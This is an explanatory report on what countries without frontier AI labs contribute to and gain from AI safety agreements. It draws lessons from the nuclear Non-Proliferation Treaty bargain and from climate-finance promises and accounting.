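# What countries without frontier AI labs contribute to and gain from AI safety agreements

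## The countries concerned, and what an AI safety agreement asks of them

An AI safety agreement is any text in which governments jointly commit to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence, from a non-binding declaration to a treaty. Governments on every continent have endorsed such texts, and most of them represent countries where nobody builds the most capable systems. These governments are making promises about a technology that foreign companies develop under foreign law. Their countries range from rich to very poor. Some expect help in return for signing, and a few are trying to build competitive models themselves.

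### Where frontier models come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company or institute that builds such models. Nearly all frontier labs are in the United States and China. On the research group Epoch AI's index for comparing models, the top model since 2023 has always come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts a wider, hand-picked set of "notable" models, which includes heavily cited as well as record-breaking work. For 2025 it lists 50 from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom.

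Few countries have frontier AI labs, largely because of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) needed to train and run AI models. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, which sell for $220 million or more each, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's yearly output, mainly on data centres for AI. The World Bank concludes that building frontier models is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries.

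*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a country as having no frontier developer if no company headquartered there had trained a model on the scale of 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. The threshold comes from a 2025 Californian law. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their training compute below the threshold. The rule relies on estimates because the biggest developers have stopped publishing such details. Its advantage is that it reflects whether a government can regulate the firm that trains the model, which governments care about. Schwab and colleagues write that countries without a lab must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

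### Rich countries without labs, poor countries without labs, and China

Countries without a frontier lab are not the same group as the Global South, a political grouping of developing countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific that has no fixed list of members. Norway and Finland have no frontier lab but are among the richest countries in the world, while China has several labs and counts itself among the developing countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, use the related term "Global Majority" for countries with a history of economic marginalisation. They include China as the notable exception to members' usual dependence on AI systems from abroad.

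India and the Gulf states fit neither description well, since they build their own models but have not reached the frontier. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) group India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that want technological and regulatory autonomy. They describe most African Union members as putting development first, South-East Asian states as balancing between outside rulebooks, and the small island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean as working mainly through regional and UN bodies. They doubt that these countries will act as one bloc soon, and expect looser alliances on particular problems, such as the price of compute or data in local languages. So Finland and Kenya may well have wanted different things when they signed the same text in September 2026.

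### From declaration to treaty

Most AI safety agreements are not legally binding, but a government that endorses one is still called a signatory. The loosest form of agreement is the declaration, which ministers or leaders adopt at a meeting, as they did at the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits of 2023 to 2025. Seventeen Latin American and Caribbean countries adopted a regional declaration in Cartagena in August 2024, and 49 African countries and the African Union endorsed another in Kigali in April 2025.

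A leaders' call is shorter, stays open to new names, and mostly makes demands of other people. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative with Norway, asks three things:

- Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to do the job.
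- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should look into founding an international body that could set standards, help to check compliance and call governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

Leaders from 20 states and the European Commission signed the first call. A second call came from Paris on 9 November 2026, and this time AI developers endorsed the text alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

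A shared framework is a template from which each country builds its own rules and institutions. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed one for managing AI risks. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told reporters that it was neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An organisation goes further than a framework because it has members, staff and a budget, and keeps working between summits.

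The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is the first AI treaty, and it legally binds the states that ratify it. It commits them to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets each choose how to adapt its own legislation. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues found that five were Latin American, the rest were high-income countries, and none were African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025, when the text was already open for signature. Governments without labs have also written little binding law at home. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are legally binding, and none outside the European Union requires a model developer to submit to evaluation. An international agreement could therefore give such a government leverage over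 developers that its own laws do not provide.

### What a country without a lab can give, and what it can ask for

A country without a frontier AI lab contributes first by signing. A safety text signed only by wealthy states would look like an agreement among a select few, and the signatures of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan on the September call make that criticism harder to sustain. Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, however little compute it owns. A country can also host meetings, as Barbados did in November 2026 with a special summit on AI safety held with the UN.

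Other contributions are material. A government can open or close its market to AI products. Several African states mine metals that the chip industry needs. In 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo produced 52 per cent of the world's tantalum, which is used in the capacitors of advanced chips, and Rwanda and Nigeria produced about 16 per cent each. Countries can also provide energy, land and water for data centres, though not all can spare them. In 2023, during a drought, people in Uruguay protested against a large data centre that Google planned to build there.

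Developers train their models mostly on material in a few languages, so speakers of other languages can supply text and recordings that no lab has. They can also supply test results, since a model that behaves well in English may fail in a language its developers never checked.

The last item is restraint, a promise not to build or host dangerous systems. A country that could not build one anyway gives up little today by promising not to. The promise not to host them could matter more. The World Bank warns that without a common minimum of safeguards, poor countries may remove their own to attract investment, and a shared promise reduces that pressure.

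In return, a government can ask for a voice in writing the rules, which many lack. The World Bank cites a UN count of participation in seven AI initiatives from outside the UN system. Seven countries, all high-income, were party to all of them, and 118, mostly developing countries, were party to none. A government can also ask for capacity building, meaning help with the skills, equipment, data and institutions it needs to use, test and regulate AI itself. That may include an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It can ask for benefit sharing, which gives countries that do not build frontier models a share of the access, money or technology that comes from them. It can also ask for early warning of incidents and for compensation when a foreign model causes harm in its country.

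Of the items on that list, the September call covers expertise, evaluation and incident reports. It warns against widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, but does not specify an amount of money, offer compute or mention compensation.

### When joining pays

A government weighing an agreement has four quantities to compare. V is the value to the country of the added safety. B stands for the side benefits, such as money, training or access to models. C is the cost of joining: reporting duties, officials' time, and rules that may slow local firms. O is the outside option, what the country can expect if it stays out, including offers from rival powers. The country joins when

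V + B − C > O

With the invented values V = 2, B = 1, C = 1 and O = 1, the left side is 2, which is more than 1, so the country joins. If a rival power then offers cheap models and data centres to countries that stay out, and O rises to 3, the agreement's sponsors must raise B above 2 to win the country back.

Two common complaints about safety agreements are claims about C. One is gatekeeping, the use of safety rules to keep a technology under the control of those who already have it. The other is crowding out, when one priority displaces another that needs the same attention, money or negotiating time. A government that believes either complaint will estimate C to be much higher than the text of the agreement suggests.

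A large V can outweigh a large C. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), states accepted international nuclear inspections, even though these were expensive and intruded on their sovereignty, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. The paper largely assumes that states believed this, and the nuclear bargain also had side benefits. Concern about AI is spreading. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised it at the UN's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017.

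Proposals for AI treaties have mostly relied on benefits to attract countries far from the frontier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that offering a share of AI resources and technology could draw in states that are not in the lead. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier plan for a single international lab, predicts that countries would join for economic benefits and greater safety even if they never saw the lab's internal research.

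*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) formally models a similar joining condition for two states racing to build advanced AI. Each state weighs a treaty against its chance of winning the race and the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and the state that is behind can offer concessions to persuade the leader to join. A country without a lab is not in the race, so if it stays out of a treaty, it gets what others will give it and whatever safety benefits reach it anyway.

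That second part weakens the case for signing, because every country would benefit if the United States and China made their labs safer, whether or not it had signed. Suppose the country in the first example would get 1.5 of its 2 units of safety without signing. Then O is 2.5 instead of 1, and joining is worthwhile only if B exceeds 1.5. The smaller the country's own effect on safety, the more the case for signing depends on side benefits.

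A country also has to discount a promised side benefit for the chance that it won't arrive. If the country expects to receive the benefit only half the time, the promise is worth half as much, so a sponsor who needs the offer to be worth more than 2 must promise more than 4. A sponsor with a record of broken promises has to promise more in every later agreement.

The formula can mislead when the text is only a declaration. C is then close to zero, and a government can sign and still accept the rival's offer, so O barely counts against joining. A long list of signatories to a declaration is therefore weak evidence that any of them expects much from it.

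### Leverage is something else

A country's leverage is what the other parties lose if it stays out. Leverage is not part of the joining condition, because a country can badly want to join an agreement that would lose little without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans. The United States and China would get the first seats on the treaty's executive council, and other countries could get seats later if they have "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The proposal keeps the number of parties small so that the agreement stays flexible. A country with much to fear from superintelligence but no leverage over its development would not get a seat on the council.

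The country's leverage determines how large a B it can obtain. In the earlier case where it needs side benefits above 2, if the others would lose only 0.5 from its absence, they have no reason to give up 2 to keep it, and it stays out. The bargain can still work when a benefit is worth far more to the receiver than the giver loses by providing it. The MAGIC proposal relied on this, since its advances could reach one more member at little or no extra cost, whereas chips or money given to one member are no longer available to the others.

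Some countries without frontier labs have plenty of leverage, such as the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML. Minerals give a country less leverage than one might expect from production figures, because much of the power lies with whoever processes the ore. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, from which refiners extract gallium, another metal in fast chips. But it sent 81.5 per cent of its bauxite to China in 2022, and China produced 99 per cent of the world's gallium in 2025. A large market can also give less leverage than expected. When a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025 for breaking consumer and data protection law, the company replied that it might leave the country, the most populous in Africa. The World Bank recommends that regulators cooperate across borders, since a company can leave one market more easily than a whole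 region.

### Who is there to receive the help

Safety and side benefits both depend on having people at home who can use them. According to the World Bank, high-income countries host more than 500 computer security incident response teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the leading international body in the field. Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026* in November 2026 to illustrate the shortage, but said less precisely that high-income countries have 500 teams and low-income countries have six. The ratio between these numbers means little, because the first counts teams and the second counts countries with a team in a particular association. The data come from a World Bank note, de Salins and Collett (2024), in *Digital First Responders*, and cover teams for cyberattacks in general, not for AI.

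The gap is still wide, and cyberattacks are one way a frontier model can hurt a country that had no part in building it. In December 2025 hackers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to attack government agencies in Mexico, which is not even a low-income country. They took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

Outsiders also know how to help build such teams. The World Bank helped 64 countries strengthen their cyber defences between 2014 and 2024, and in the Kyrgyz Republic it paid for and helped set up the government's team (World Bank, 2025). Until a country has a team, the incident reports that the September call asks governments to share will reach nobody there who can act on them.

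## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: restraint in exchange for peaceful technology

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the best-known case of governments trading restraint for help. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968, took effect in 1970, and now has 191 member states. People who propose international agreements on AI often cite it as the example to follow. Most of its members could not have built a nuclear weapon when they joined, just as most governments today could not build a frontier model, so what those members asked for and received is directly relevant to AI agreements.

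### Who promised what

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the full text online as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

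Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they also accept "safeguards", the inspections and bookkeeping by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These safeguards cover all the nuclear material in each country. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept them.

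Article IV sets out what countries get in return for restraint. Every member keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all members promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Members that are able to must also co-operate in developing nuclear energy abroad, giving due consideration to the needs of developing areas. The article specifies no sums, dates or suppliers. Article V, now mostly forgotten, promised cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as digging canals.

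Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that states must also bring these negotiations to a conclusion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's negotiators deliberately made the weaker side's promises far easier to check than the promises it received. An inspector can find out whether plutonium is missing, but nobody can measure whether a rich country has done enough to facilitate the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

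### What Mexico asked for

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft to the disarmament committee in Geneva. It had an article on peaceful uses but addressed disarmament only in the preamble. A month later Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed amendments. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) contains the American files on what followed, and a State Department telegram records Mexico's wording on peaceful technology and explosions.

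| Subject | Mexico's draft, September 1967 | The treaty, 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful technology | States able to help "have the duty to contribute" | They "shall also co-operate in contributing" |
| Civil nuclear explosions | Nuclear-weapon states "shall provide adequate means and facilities" | Every member "undertakes to take appropriate measures" to make the benefits available |
| Disarmament | Negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on listed steps, including a test ban and the destruction of stockpiles | Negotiate "in good faith" on "effective measures", with an end to the arms race "at an early date" |

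Both superpowers refused the word "duty". The American delegation also disliked "all speed", because other governments could use the phrase at later conferences to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking their word. The chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, was less worried about a disarmament article. He reasoned that the two powers would be negotiating for many years anyway, so saying so in the treaty would do no harm. Sweden later won some stronger wording, including "at an early date" and the word "nuclear" before "disarmament".

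Mexico influenced the treaty even though it never threatened to stay out. García Robles's confidential *Report of the Representative of Mexico* (1968) records that when he arrived in New York for the final round, he told both superpowers that Mexico would vote for the draft even if nothing changed. He offered them other countries' votes. Mexico had just led the talks that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and Rodriguez's *Mexican Leadership in Addressing Nuclear Risks, 1962-1968* describes how its diplomats used that treaty and the region's support as leverage. The Latin American group proposed six changes in May 1968, and the superpowers accepted two almost word for word and three in part.

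García Robles estimated that the improvements brought at least twenty more votes than the superpowers had expected. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against, and Argentina and Brazil abstained. García Robles also warned that many of the 95 states in favour had attached reservations that made an early signature doubtful.

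The change he was proudest of concerned Article V, which promised countries without the bomb the benefits of civil nuclear explosions through an international body on which they were properly represented. He expected those benefits to become enormously important soon, but they never came. American officials had already told Japan in 1967 that a civil explosive device was no different from a weapon, and Burr calls the article "virtually a dead letter". So the side benefit Mexico had worked hardest to win was a technology that suppliers had little intention of providing.

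Article IV's promise of peaceful nuclear technology fared better, with limits. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, calling it a peaceful explosion, the United States and other suppliers tightened controls on equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from used fuel. Reactors and medical isotopes remained available, but the right to share in a technology meant less in practice the closer that technology was to a weapon.

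### Technical cooperation, and who pays for it

Developing countries get their most regular help through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. A government agrees on priorities with the agency, usually tied to its national development plan, and proposes projects for a two-year cycle. Agency staff screen the proposals, and the agency's board approves the programme. The help comes mostly as experts, training and equipment, and rarely as cash.

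Much of the peaceful technology has little to do with power stations. In a June 2026 statement to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the G-77 (2026), the main grouping of developing countries at the United Nations, praised the agency's recent work on cancer treatment, water management and animal disease. It also praised a laboratory in the Galápagos that tracks microplastics, and pilot plants in Argentina, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines that use radiation to recycle plastic. Eleven of the 18 centres that anchor the agency's cancer initiative are in G-77 countries.

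The money comes mainly from the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which member states contribute voluntarily. The target for 2024 was €96 million, an average of about €640,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries and territories that receive help. According to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid their share or more that year, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. IAEA accounts show that the agency's total revenue in 2024 was €724.1 million, including €423.3 million from compulsory dues.

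Donors paid 99.6 per cent of the fund's target for 2025. The G-77 complains that the target is small, that more countries now share the programme, and that new resources for it fell in 2025. It wants funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable", which voluntary contributions cannot guarantee. Inspections, by contrast, draw mainly on the compulsory budget.

In the same statements, the G-77 insisted that nuclear safety must not hamper technology transfer and that nuclear security must not become a condition for receiving projects. Developing countries have worried about gatekeeping for decades, even within an agency whose job includes promoting nuclear technology.

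Any IAEA member can apply for technical cooperation, whether or not it belongs to the NPT. Pakistan built nuclear weapons outside the treaty and still receives projects. India has never signed the treaty, yet its ambassador read out one of the G-77's two statements in June. A benefit that a country can have without joining counts equally on both sides of the joining condition, so it gives the country no reason to join.

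### Did the exchange keep countries from building the bomb?

Between 1950 and 2000, pairs of countries signed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation. In his 2009 article *Spreading Temptation*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann compared these agreements with the history of weapons programmes. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to finish one, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even seemingly innocent help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the odds. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help provides people and material that a bomb project also needs, so a frightened government expects the project to be cheaper and more likely to succeed. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

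Many of those agreements had nothing to do with the NPT. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, examines something closer to the treaty's own bargain, IAEA technical cooperation. Countries that received projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle, meaning the production and processing of reactor fuel, were more likely to have sought nuclear weapons since 1972. This fits poorly with the official account, in which such help rewards countries for giving up nuclear weapons.

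Both findings face the objection that countries already interested in a bomb may be the keenest to ask for reactors, so the ambition may have come before the help. Statistical controls deal with this only partly, and few countries have ever begun a weapons programme, so a handful of cases strongly affect the results. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) disputed the wider link, finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. An energy programme adds technical capacity, but it also attracts scrutiny and gives a government more to lose from sanctions.

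The treaty itself seems to have helped. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), accounted for the fact that states with no interest in nuclear weapons are more likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue a bomb. The raw numbers are consistent with this. In the mid-1960s, American intelligence counted as many as 15 countries with reasons to build nuclear weapons. Five more countries have built them since the treaty opened for signature, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). How much of that difference the treaty explains is still disputed.

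*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the treaty restrained countries because of pressure from the two superpowers. Both wanted few nuclear states, so they colluded during the Cold War to press all other countries, including their own allies, not to acquire nuclear weapons. On this account, the treaty was more like a cartel's agreement than a trade in which countries without nuclear weapons accepted restraint in return for peaceful technology.

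The archives give that view considerable support. State Department officials urged joining Moscow in opposing Mexico's last amendments. The Soviet Union pressed Japan to sign. West Germany worried about losing American protection, and President Johnson reaffirmed the United States' defence treaties at the signing ceremony partly to reassure it. Canada warned India that refusing to sign could put aid and nuclear cooperation at risk. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, whose government thought it might need a bomb, refused anyway, citing China and Pakistan.

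Some historians therefore regard the "grand bargain" of restraint in exchange for technology and disarmament as a later interpretation. NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), a set of lecture notes, places the technology and disarmament provisions, Articles IV and VI, near the end of the negotiation. British papers from the talks are mostly about NATO and inspections and contain little on either article. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, since concessions tend to come late. American files show that officials had been preparing a disarmament article as a fallback because they thought they needed the votes.

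The two readings are compatible because they apply to different countries. A State Department plan of April 1968 separated "near-nuclear" countries such as India from the large majority with no prospect of building weapons, whose main reason to join should be the added security. Promises of technology and disarmament helped win that majority's support in the General Assembly. For the few countries that could have built a bomb, alliances and pressure probably mattered more.

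### When one side feels short-changed

The treaty's original term was 25 years. In May 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it, and for how long, which gave the states without nuclear weapons their strongest bargaining position yet. Those states agreed to extend it indefinitely. In return they got stronger review conferences, a set of principles that included finishing a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

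The test-ban treaty opened for signature on time, but the US Senate refused to ratify it and it has never entered into force. The Middle East zone has not been established. The states without weapons could no longer respond by letting the NPT lapse.

The non-nuclear states were left with the review conference, held roughly every five years. It works by consensus, like the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, so one government can block a text. The 2010 conference agreed on one. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on the zone free of weapons of mass destruction that had been promised for the Middle East in 1995. In 2022 Russia blocked that year's text over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops occupied.

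The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May, the third in a row to fail. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put his final draft to the members because he saw that they did not agree. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the deadlock to a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural decision, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

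Iran was the immediate cause of the review conference's failure to reach consensus, but the five nuclear-weapon states, who agreed on little else, had already worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists among the commitments removed the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle them to keep their weapons indefinitely. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa complained afterwards that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility when others had shown a great deal.

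However, North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, in 2003. In 2017, many frustrated governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. These governments most likely stay in the NPT because they value inspections of their neighbours, even if the other promises are not kept. This suggests that an AI agreement could also disappoint its weaker members for decades and survive, as long as it makes them safer. That is less reassuring for countries that would join for the side benefits.

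### AI proposals that borrow the design

OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI projects, able to inspect systems and check them against safety standards. Their proposal mostly covered inspection, the Article III side of the nuclear exchange. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, came closer to proposing the full exchange. They called for an AI safety agency that would draw on the NPT and the IAEA, and for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries. They wanted governments to ask the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to draft the treaty.

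Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology abroad. It proposes that member countries regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe systems with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls on AI chips to keep outsiders from undercutting the rules. These benefits would be much harder for non-members to get than IAEA technical cooperation is for countries outside the NPT. The plan makes membership more attractive and leaves non-members worse off, which gives a poor country a stronger reason to join. It depends on having no rival supplier, and it will look like gatekeeping to anyone who doubts that members will share the benefits.

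It is harder to decide what to share. Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), compare sharing resources such as compute and data, widening access to AI systems, and transferring some of the money that AI earns. They warn that sharing some resources and capabilities without safeguards could create security risks. Fuhrmann's findings suggest taking this warning seriously, because compute and training skills can help build dangerous models as well as helpful ones. Giving countries access to a model that runs on its developer's computers shares less of these resources and skills, but the developer can cut off access. Transferring money carries little security risk, but money is usually the hardest thing to get.

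An AI agency could unintentionally copy the IAEA's funding structure. If compulsory dues funded inspections and voluntary contributions funded benefits, poor members would raise the same complaint as the G-77 within a few years.

### What a country that cannot build a frontier model gives up

A country with no reactors gave up very little under Article II in 1968 beyond the option to acquire nuclear weapons later. The strictest proposals for AI agreements would require a country without frontier labs to give up more than the option to develop frontier AI later.

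*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also restrict some AI research. The threshold for the ban is one hundredth of the 10²⁶ operations that Schwab and colleagues used to identify frontier developers.

A common rule of thumb gives the operations needed to train a language model as

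operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A modest model for a group of African languages, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or 8.4 × 10²² operations. Its makers could train it, but only with approval and under monitoring. Falcon 180B, which a state-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates released in 2023, had 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so a new run of that size would be illegal.

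The rules would also cover hardware. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A university with a modest cluster would have to accept monitoring or move its chips. In 1968 a Brazilian ambassador objected that the NPT would put his country under a "technological freeze", and Brazil or the United Arab Emirates could make much the same objection to this proposal.

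The proposal is fairer than the NPT in one important way, because the United States and China would have to stop too. But they would still run the executive council, and the thresholds could change after other countries had signed. As inducements, the proposal mentions security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with economic sanctions where these fail. It does not specify how much access members would get, so they could hold suppliers to even less than they can under Article IV.

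The proposal's estimates suggest that these countries could ask for more. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped and nobody else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Once the leaders had stopped, the halt would depend on the restraint of countries like India and the Emirates, which would give them more leverage than most NPT members had in 1968. A country with neither chips nor developers would still have little to bargain with except its vote and its refusal to host someone else's data centre, unless it negotiated as part of a bloc, as the Latin American countries did.

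## Climate finance: money promised in exchange for commitments

The Non-Proliferation Treaty committed its members to share peaceful technology but never set an amount, whereas climate negotiators did. At the 2009 UN conference in Copenhagen, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. In return, they expected those countries to take meaningful action on emissions and report on it openly. The money arrived late, and governments still disagree about how much there was.

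The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this exchange to almost every country. Each government writes its own climate plan, and many developing countries divided theirs into what they would do alone and what they would do if they received foreign money. The non-nuclear states never had the protection of such a condition, since their promise not to build a bomb did not depend on payments.

### Two years late

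The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, usually keeps the tally. It counts public money, export credits and the private investment that public money attracts. According to the OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024), the total first passed the $100 billion goal in 2022, two years after the deadline, when it rose from $89.6 billion to $115.9 billion.

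Governments had meanwhile extended the goal to 2025. The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026). Figures showing whether donors met the goal in 2025, its final year, will not appear before 2027, 18 years after donors made the promise in Copenhagen.

Low-income countries received $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7 per cent of the climate finance from developed economies, which was less than in 2022. Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reported that adaptation received $34.7 billion, about a quarter of the total. Both shares are small partly because so much of the money is lent on terms that require a return. A wind farm in a middle-income country can earn enough to repay a loan, but a sea wall in a poor country usually can't.

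### What a loan is worth

Loans made up two-thirds of public climate finance in 2021 and 2022, according to the *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025) by the anti-poverty charities Oxfam and CARE. The OECD's total counts each loan at face value, the full sum lent, although the borrower has to repay it. The alternative is to count only the grant equivalent, the part of the loan that amounts to a gift.

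Suppose a government lends $100 million at 2 per cent interest, and the borrower repays the whole sum after 20 years. The lender receives $2 million a year and then $100 million at the end. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and with a discount rate of 5 per cent a year the repayments are worth, in millions of dollars,

2/1.05 + 2/1.05² + … + 2/1.05²⁰ + 100/1.05²⁰ ≈ 24.9 + 37.7 = 62.6

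The lender provides $100 million and gets back repayments worth $62.6 million today, so the gift is about $37 million. Counted at face value, the loan adds as much to the total as a $100 million grant. So would a $100 million loan at 5 per cent interest, which would contain no gift.

The loan's value as a grant depends heavily on the discount rate. It is $15 million at 3 per cent and $68 million at 10 per cent. A low rate is closer to what a rich government pays to borrow, so it better measures the lender's sacrifice. A high rate better measures the borrower's gain, because it is closer to what a poor government would pay on the open market.

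The Paris Agreement's reporting rules allow donors to report grant equivalents but don't require it. Donors do so inconsistently, according to *Climate Finance Short Changed* (2026), which argues that counting loans at face value gives them a reason to lend where poor countries need grants.

Oxfam publishes its own estimate of what it calls the "true value" of climate finance. The 2022 figure is from its shadow report, and the 2024 figures are from its *Rich countries exaggerating “true value” of climate finance by about $100 billion*.

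| | OECD total | Oxfam's "true value" |
|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, 2022 | $115.9 billion | $28–35 billion |
| All climate finance, 2024 | $136.7 billion | $33–45 billion |
| Adaptation only, 2024 | $34.7 billion | $15–18 billion |

The loan calculation explains only part of the gap. eNCA's *Rich nations topped $100bn climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* reported that $101.6 billion of the 2024 total was public money. If two-thirds of that were loans like the one above and the rest were grants, the grant equivalent would be about $59 billion. Oxfam's figure is lower, which suggests that many real loans have harder terms than 2 per cent over 20 years. In its past reports, Oxfam has also counted less of the money for projects in which climate was only a minor aim.

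Counting a loan at face value makes some sense, because a country that wants to build a solar plant needs the whole $100 million at the start and can repay it from the plant's income. The Copenhagen promise was also to "mobilise" money, which can cover loans and private investment. But governments did not adopt detailed accounting rules until 2018, nine years after they had agreed on the sum, and by then every donor knew which method made its contribution look largest.

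### New money or relabelled aid

The Copenhagen text described the money as "new and additional". Governments have never agreed on what it should be additional to.

A donor might spend $1 billion a year on foreign aid, including $200 million on climate projects. If it spends $400 million on climate the next year but keeps total aid at $1 billion, its reported climate finance doubles, but developing countries as a group receive no more money. The extra $200 million comes out of other aid, such as funding for clinics or schools. This is called crowding out, and it isn't visible in the climate total alone.

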